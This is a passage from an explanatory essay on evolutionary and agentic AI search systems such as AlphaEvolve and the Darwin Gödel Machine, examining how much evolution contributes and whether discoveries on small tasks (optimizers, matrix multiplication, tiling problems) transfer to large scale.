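If a job would take 10% of a machine's free processor capacity and 10% of its free memory, the machine scores −2.2. If the job would take 50% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory, the score is −5.8. The formula's last two terms penalise this imbalance, so a machine is less likely to run out of one resource while the other sits idle. Using the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity across Google's data centres.

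AlphaEvolve also made a routine used in training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It sped up the attention calculation in another Transformer by 32%. It also simplified a chip circuit, but this mattered less because other design tools found the same saving independently. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer for about 75% and improved on it for about 20%.

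Google's engineers could use most of these improvements immediately, but they had designed the systems that AlphaEvolve was improving. The scheduling formula, for instance, evolved from one already in use. Speeding up a component of a complex AI system is a much easier task for a search than producing the whole system.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to the agent that makes the edits. The system starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The chosen agent analyses the record of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The system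 relies on tests to judge changes, whereas Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent's new features included more precise file editing and the ability to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. They also raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model not used in the search, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

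Two controls did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one poor change made later improvements harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents. The archive kept them, but a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

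However, the language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents never changed. The search found better ways to use abilities that gradient descent had already produced, and it had plenty of room for improvement because the starting agent was basic. The best agent still fell short of the strongest commercial systems, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Hyperagents* makes the procedure for modifying the agent editable as well. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while it works.

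### How much does evolution contribute?

A language model can write programs without any evolution, so a fair test compares evolutionary search with asking the model many times and keeping the best answer. Gideoni and colleagues tried two simple methods that don't choose parents by fitness. In repeated sampling, the model gets the same prompt every time. In sequential sampling, it also sees a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully.

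They compared repeated sampling and sequential sampling with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had tackled, allowing each method $20 per problem. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows five of the nine. AlphaEvolve's results come from an unknown but probably much larger budget and more expert guidance.

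| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Packing circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
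| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound in the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, an extra gain about 20 times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best circle packing in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that a good formulation or a relevant theorem could decide whether AlphaEvolve made progress.

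Earlier attempts can be useful even without selection by fitness. Repeated sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised evolutionary system, in two of ten machine-learning competitions, while sequential sampling, which uses earlier attempts, did so in six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation tasks.

When the candidates were AI agents, noisy scores misled every method. The winning agents had often scored well by luck, and their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. Letting the model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer worked better than any agent the methods chose. Luck probably also inflated one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's results. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the whole benchmark, which was still more than double the original agent's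 score.

In the developers' own experiments, the systems did better with evolution than without it. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave the model only the initial prompt each time, none of five runs found the 3,003-member set, compared with two of five for the full system. That difference alone could easily be luck, but the full system's best sets were also larger on average. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication and the touching-spheres problem when it kept starting from the same program. It also did worse with only a small language model or without background information in the prompt.

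However, both teams' "no evolution" tests removed the selection of good programs together with the chance to build on any earlier program. Sequential sampling lets the model build on earlier programs without selecting them by score, and it often did as well as ShinkaEvolve. Much of the benefit that developers attribute to evolution may therefore come from showing the model its earlier programs. The design of the evolutionary loop still seems to matter for some problems, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

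The experiments may disagree because good programs were easier to find in some than in others. Evolution tends to gain most over random search where good programs are rare. A strong language model often suggests good programs, so picking the best of many suggestions can be enough. FunSearch had a weaker model and a very demanding target, which left evolution more room to improve on random search. AlphaEvolve's large lead in the touching-spheres problem fits this explanation, but its unknown budget and extra guidance could also account for the lead.

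Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger budgets. They cite later work in which a very simple evolutionary system, on a budget of hundreds of dollars per experiment, was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs. Because that system still used evolution, the result is stronger evidence against elaborate designs than against evolution itself.

By late 2026, a single agent could solve many problems of this type without an evolutionary system. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra open problems from standard optimisation libraries, including ten that had remained unsolved through nine years of work on specialised software. One agent worked on each problem for about 30 minutes on average and designed its own algorithms. The agents outperformed all human-designed software at finding and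 proving optimal solutions. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported similar results on one of these libraries with 300 agents.

### Are humans the only source of insight?

Holloway's remaining argument, as he put it to Mind Matters, is that "the only known source of such fundamental insights is humans".

FunSearch was an early counterexample, but only a partial one, because people spotted the useful pattern in its results. On a smaller version of the admissible-set problem, three of five runs found a complete set, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of complete sets are. The researchers then restricted later searches to symmetric sets, which made it possible to find the 3,003-member set.

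The examples from November 2026 are much stronger. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the network's size, a combination researchers had sought for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) relays their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra), with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

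Aaronson also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of one of Leslie Valiant's conjectures on the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a grid of numbers like the determinant but without the minus signs. A circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant using a number of operations that grows polynomially with the grid's size. The proofs show that no such circuit can compute the permanent, except possibly in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had treated the conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP, their field's most famous open problem. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof from earlier that month of a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009.

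On any ordinary reading, Holloway's claim is no longer true. Mathematicians would credit a person who had produced any of these results with deep insight, and it would be arbitrary to apply a stricter standard to a machine. However, people posed all these problems, and asking a good question can take as much insight as answering it. Holloway could also reserve "fundamental" for ideas that open up a new field.

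The proofs provide no evidence that random mutation and selection could have reached the same ideas from elementary operations, because the models acquired their abilities largely through gradient descent on an enormous amount of human writing. This history doesn't make the proofs unoriginal, since human mathematicians also learn from other people's work.

### The need for a score

AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out tasks requiring manual experiments. Mathematics suits the method because a computer can often check an answer with complete reliability. When it can't, an expert has to certify the result, according to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*.

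Even with automatic checking, people may have to work hard to decide what to reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Toffoli's camera example shows the same difficulty, though a language model reduces it by supplying some of the intermediate steps.

Nobody has a comparable score for general intelligence. Benchmarks measure parts of it, often with a lot of noise. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that measuring an agent's accuracy on one mathematics exam to within about half a percentage point would take more than 60 attempts at each question. A benchmark can also leave out something important. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at improving itself. That is reasonable for a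 coding agent, but they warn that if the score omits properties such as safety, the loop could make an agent's faults worse from one generation to the next.

Some abilities also take a long time to test. The Darwin Gödel Machine could produce and test 80 agents in two weeks because programming tasks are short. If each agent had to carry out a six-month plan, testing 80 agents two at a time would take 20 years. Testing them all at once would take only six months, but no agent could build on the results of another. Researchers could instead score agents on a shorter task, but success would then depend on whether skill at that task transfers to the longer one.

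## Do discoveries made on small tasks hold at large scale?

Discoveries made on small tasks often still work at large scale, but their advantage over existing methods tends to shrink. Methods for training neural networks show this pattern. In matrix multiplication, a method found for small matrices is certain to work for large ones, but the best methods can't be found by searching small matrices. A laboratory that hopes to save computation by searching on small tasks therefore needs to know both whether a discovery will still work at large scale and whether it will still be the best choice.

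### An optimizer evolved on small models

The best-known evolved discovery to reach large models is Lion, an optimizer. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (the momentum) and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Lion keeps only the momentum m. If g is the current gradient, it computes

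u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

and then updates m to 0.99m + 0.01g. Since u is either 1 or −1, every weight moves by the same amount, apart from a separate term that shrinks large weights. If a weight's momentum is −0.001 and its gradient is 0.002, the sum is −0.0007, so u is −1 and the weight rises by one learning step.

The search started from AdamW and found a rule close to it. The evolved program divided the momentum by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the sign. It also contained a useless arcsine and hyperbolic cosine, which the researchers removed by hand. Good programs were rare even near AdamW. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* reports that the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

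The researchers scored each candidate program by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. The tasks they cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger, so they also tested promising programs on larger tasks. They found that a search could keep improving its score on the small tasks while its programs got worse on a task about 500 times larger. This began early in half of 50 runs, and the runs in which it began late produced optimizers that generalised better.

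The researchers dealt with this by screening candidates in stages. A program that did well on the proxy tasks moved to a task ten times larger, and then to one a hundred times larger only if it beat the baseline. Each search trained 20,000 to 30,000 distinct programs, and testing all of them at the largest size would have taken a hundred times as much computation.

Lion passed this screening and worked on far larger models. It raised one large image model's accuracy on categories the model had not been trained to label from 85.7% to 88.3%. It also matched AdamW's results on a huge image collection with as little as a fifth of the computation. Google adopted it for a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. So a program evolved in 20-minute trials can be useful at full size, at least when the search starts from a good human design and people check the results at intermediate sizes.

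### A learning rule for games

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, went further and replaced most of a learning algorithm. People normally write the rule an agent uses to learn from rewards. In this work, a second neural network supplied the rule by setting the targets towards which the agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions.

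One version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on the Atari video games, where 1 is human performance, and outperformed the rules that people had designed. It had learned from those same games, so its success on benchmarks it had not learned from is better evidence of transfer. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) lists ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and Crafter, a survival game, among these benchmarks.

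An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020), trained such a rule only on toy environments, and it reached "non-trivial performance" on Atari. The rule did transfer from small tasks to complex ones, though its results were far short of the best. The later rule did much better after learning from complex games, which suggests that richer tasks produce a better rule. The two projects differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tasks.

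The researchers trained both rules with gradients rather than by evolutionary search, so the results are evidence about transfer from small tasks to large ones, but they don't show whether mutation and selection could have found the same rules.

### Speed-ups that shrink

Lion looks less impressive in later comparisons. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested eleven optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, using 20 to 160 word-pieces of training text per weight. They tuned each optimizer separately. They measured speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given error, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs.

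| Weights in the model | Best speed-up over AdamW | Training text saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1.4 times | 29% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 billion | about 1.3 times | 23% |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 times | 9% |

At the largest size, the faster optimizers no longer improved scores on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to the results for Muon, one of the best optimizers, and predicted that a model with seven billion weights, trained on 20 word-pieces of text per weight, would do slightly worse with Muon than with AdamW. This prediction is much less certain than the figures in the table because the model is almost six times larger than any they trained.

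Some of the advantages reported for new optimizers did not exist even on small models. Many papers claimed to halve training time, but they compared their optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing one setting in a widely copied recipe, the size of the learning step, could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. A fair comparison would have removed most of the claimed gain.

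People designed nearly all of these optimizers, so shrinking gains are not unique to evolution. Lion, the exception, did no better. It was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that Lion scaled poorly, in tests on models with 720 million weights. Optimizers that, like Lion, use only the sign of the update could beat AdamW on small models when each step processed a large batch of text, but they lost this advantage on larger models.

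Lion's developers had seen the opposite trend. On a collection of books, Lion trained a model with 336 million weights 1.5 times as fast as AdamW did, and one with 731 million weights twice as fast. They say they tuned every optimizer well, so it isn't clear why the results differ. But their largest language experiment fits the later findings. It used models with up to 7.5 billion weights and 300 billion word-pieces of text. The models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with a standard alternative, and their average score on 21 language-understanding tasks was only slightly higher, at 61.7 rather than 61.3. Lion's largest gains were on images, which Wen and colleagues did not test, and those gains may well hold.

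### Improvements that small tests miss

Small tests can also reject something that would have been valuable at full size. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, Muon was the best optimizer with little training text, but Soap and Kron outperformed it with eight times as much. The ranking could also reverse during a single run, because optimizers respond differently when the learning step shrinks towards the end.

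*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) probably shows the same problem in an evolved program. The study scored each candidate on training runs of 500 steps. Its best optimizer resembled a mixture of Lion and Adam, but averaged squared gradients with a factor of 0.936. A running average with factor β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, which is about 16 here, compared with 1,000 for the common setting of 0.999. A 500-step run is too short to show much of the benefit of averaging over 1,000 steps. The researchers recognise that the shorter average may suit short runs and say that longer training needs investigation.

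The staged screening used for Lion does not prevent this kind of error. It removes programs that do well on small tasks and fail on larger ones, but it also discards any program that starts to help only at a hundred times the size of the proxy, before testing it at that size. One remedy would be to promote some candidates because their results improve with size, even if they are still behind. That takes more computation, since detecting a trend requires testing every candidate at two or more sizes.

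### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a rare case in which transfer is guaranteed. The usual method for two 2×2 matrices A and B takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums and differences of entries and reusing the results. For example, two of his seven products are

P = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) and Q = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

Adding P and Q cancels the A₁₁B₂₂ terms and leaves A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, the top-right entry of the answer. The method saves a multiplication by using P and Q again in other entries.

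The same formulas work if the entries are themselves matrices, because they never change the order of two factors. You can therefore cut a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks, use Strassen's formulas on the blocks, and use them again inside each of the seven block products. That takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each doubling of the size multiplies the work by seven, so the work for n×n matrices grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81 (Chan, *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication*, 2020). The computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explains in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that this is why researchers study small matrices, since it's hard for a person to look at a 100×100 matrix and think of the best algorithm.

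In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. This gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.79. Applied recursively, six levels deep, to matrices with 4,096 rows, the new method takes 12.2 billion multiplications, compared with 13.8 billion for Strassen's and 68.7 billion for the standard method. Because the method can be applied recursively, it provably works on large matrices without having to be tested on them.

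But theorists had long known methods with much lower exponents. By early 2026 the record was about 2.371. A 4×4 method would need 26 or fewer multiplications to match that, whereas AlphaEvolve had reduced the number from 49 to 48. The record methods combine many products at once instead of building on a formula for small matrices, and they save work only when the matrices are enormous.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The original argument did not construct an algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then built one, and it shows why a search on small cases would have missed the idea. The basic step computes c + 2 products of polynomials using only c multiplications. It encodes the polynomials as differences between neighbours, so that when the results are added up nearly everything cancels.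 What remains is the first product and the last, with a stretch of zeros between them in which part of an extra product fits. The price is that the encoded polynomials are slightly longer. Repeating the step in many variables amplifies the gain, and the exponent can then come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The table shows the value of this formula for several choices of c.

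| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.000 |
| 3 | 2.691 |
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

With c = 2 the construction is no better than the method taught in school, so someone who tried the smallest version would have had no reason to continue. The construction first beats the old record at c = 10, and only with many variables and repeated rounds.

On November 24, OpenAI released a second proof, which shows that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A faster algorithm would make it possible to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until it was smaller than a separately proved limit allows. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) had already shown that the ingredients of the October proof could not give an exponent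 below 9/4, but it had not ruled out other approaches.

A language model produced these proofs by reasoning about all sizes together, whereas AlphaEvolve had worked on one small size at a time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes its October results to an unreleased general-purpose model and says that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. These descriptions apply to the October collection as a whole, and the 9/4 proofs may have taken more. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that at least one of the major results fell outside the standard procedure, and that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 problems.

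Knowledge about large matrices doesn't transfer well to small ones either. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so great that it would be faster only on matrices far too large for any computer. The lower bound is also loose at small sizes. It shows only that a 4×4 product needs at least 12 multiplications, while the best known method for complex numbers uses about 48. Searching on small matrices is therefore still worthwhile for making software faster, even though it was a poor way to find the exponent.

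### Programs that must work for every n

Many mathematical problems have a version for each whole number n, such as finding the best pattern on an n×n grid. A search can look for the best pattern at one size, or for a program that takes n and builds a pattern of that size. The second kind of search can score programs on small n, where checking is quick. A program that uses the right idea will then produce good patterns at sizes too large to search directly.

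Some discoveries made on small tasks have held at larger scale. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes turned results for a limited number of inputs into a formula valid for all inputs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists two of that project's successes. One is a set of new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. The other is an optimal arrangement for a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

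Small cases can also mislead in the tiling problem. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n×n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The obvious approach leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills the two staircases on either side, which takes 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3.

| Size of grid | Diagonal pattern | Fewest possible tiles |
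|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 × 9 | 16 | 12 |
| 16 × 16 | 30 | 21 |
| 2025 × 2025 | 4,048 | 2,112 |

On 2×2 and 3×3 grids the diagonal pattern is the best possible, so a search scored only on those sizes would give it the top score. At 4×4 it uses one tile too many, and at the size set in the Olympiad it uses nearly twice as many as necessary. The better idea already works at 4×4, where one large tile goes in the middle and four others are arranged around it like a pinwheel. A test is therefore useful only if the grid is large enough for the right idea to beat the obvious one, and nobody knows that size before the problem is solved.

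A program can also pass at every size tested and fail at the next. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A search that rewarded formulas for producing primes and stopped testing at 39 would give this one a perfect score. More tests reduce the risk of such errors, but only a proof rules them out. The researchers who applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics therefore combined it with two other AI systems, Deep Think and AlphaProof, which can try to prove that a pattern holds for every n.

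### Signs that a small result will transfer

The best sign that a discovery will hold at large scale is a reason it works that doesn't depend on size, such as the recursion that extends Strassen's method to matrices of any size. Such reasons are rare for learning systems, so engineers usually have to measure at several sizes. The strongest test is to use the smaller sizes to predict the result at the largest before running it. Wen and colleagues did this for AdamW's settings. They fitted formulas to the best settings for models with up to about half a billion weights, then used the formulas to choose settings for a model with 1.2 billion. The resulting error was within 0.003 of the lowest found by a full search at that size. A setting that has to change with size can therefore transfer if the change follows a regular rule.

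For a fair comparison, the baseline has to be tuned as carefully as the new method at every size, and both have to be trained to completion. An advantage that shrinks from 1.4 to 1.3 to 1.1 times as size increases may disappear at larger sizes, even though the new method was better at every size tested.

A discovered program is also more likely to work at large scale if it is short and its settings are plain numbers. Lion's developers simplified their programs partly because they expected simple ones to generalise better, and AutoML-Zero's accidental formulas show what can go wrong when a setting depends on an unrelated quantity. Varied proxy tasks make such coincidences less likely to survive.

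Finally, the small task has to resemble the large one in the ways that matter. For optimizers, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists these as the shape of the error landscape, the statistics of the gradients, the scale and the limits of the hardware. An engineer can measure some of these before committing to a large run. It is much harder to say what a small task would have to share with general intelligence. Until we can, even carefully measured success on a small task is weak evidence.
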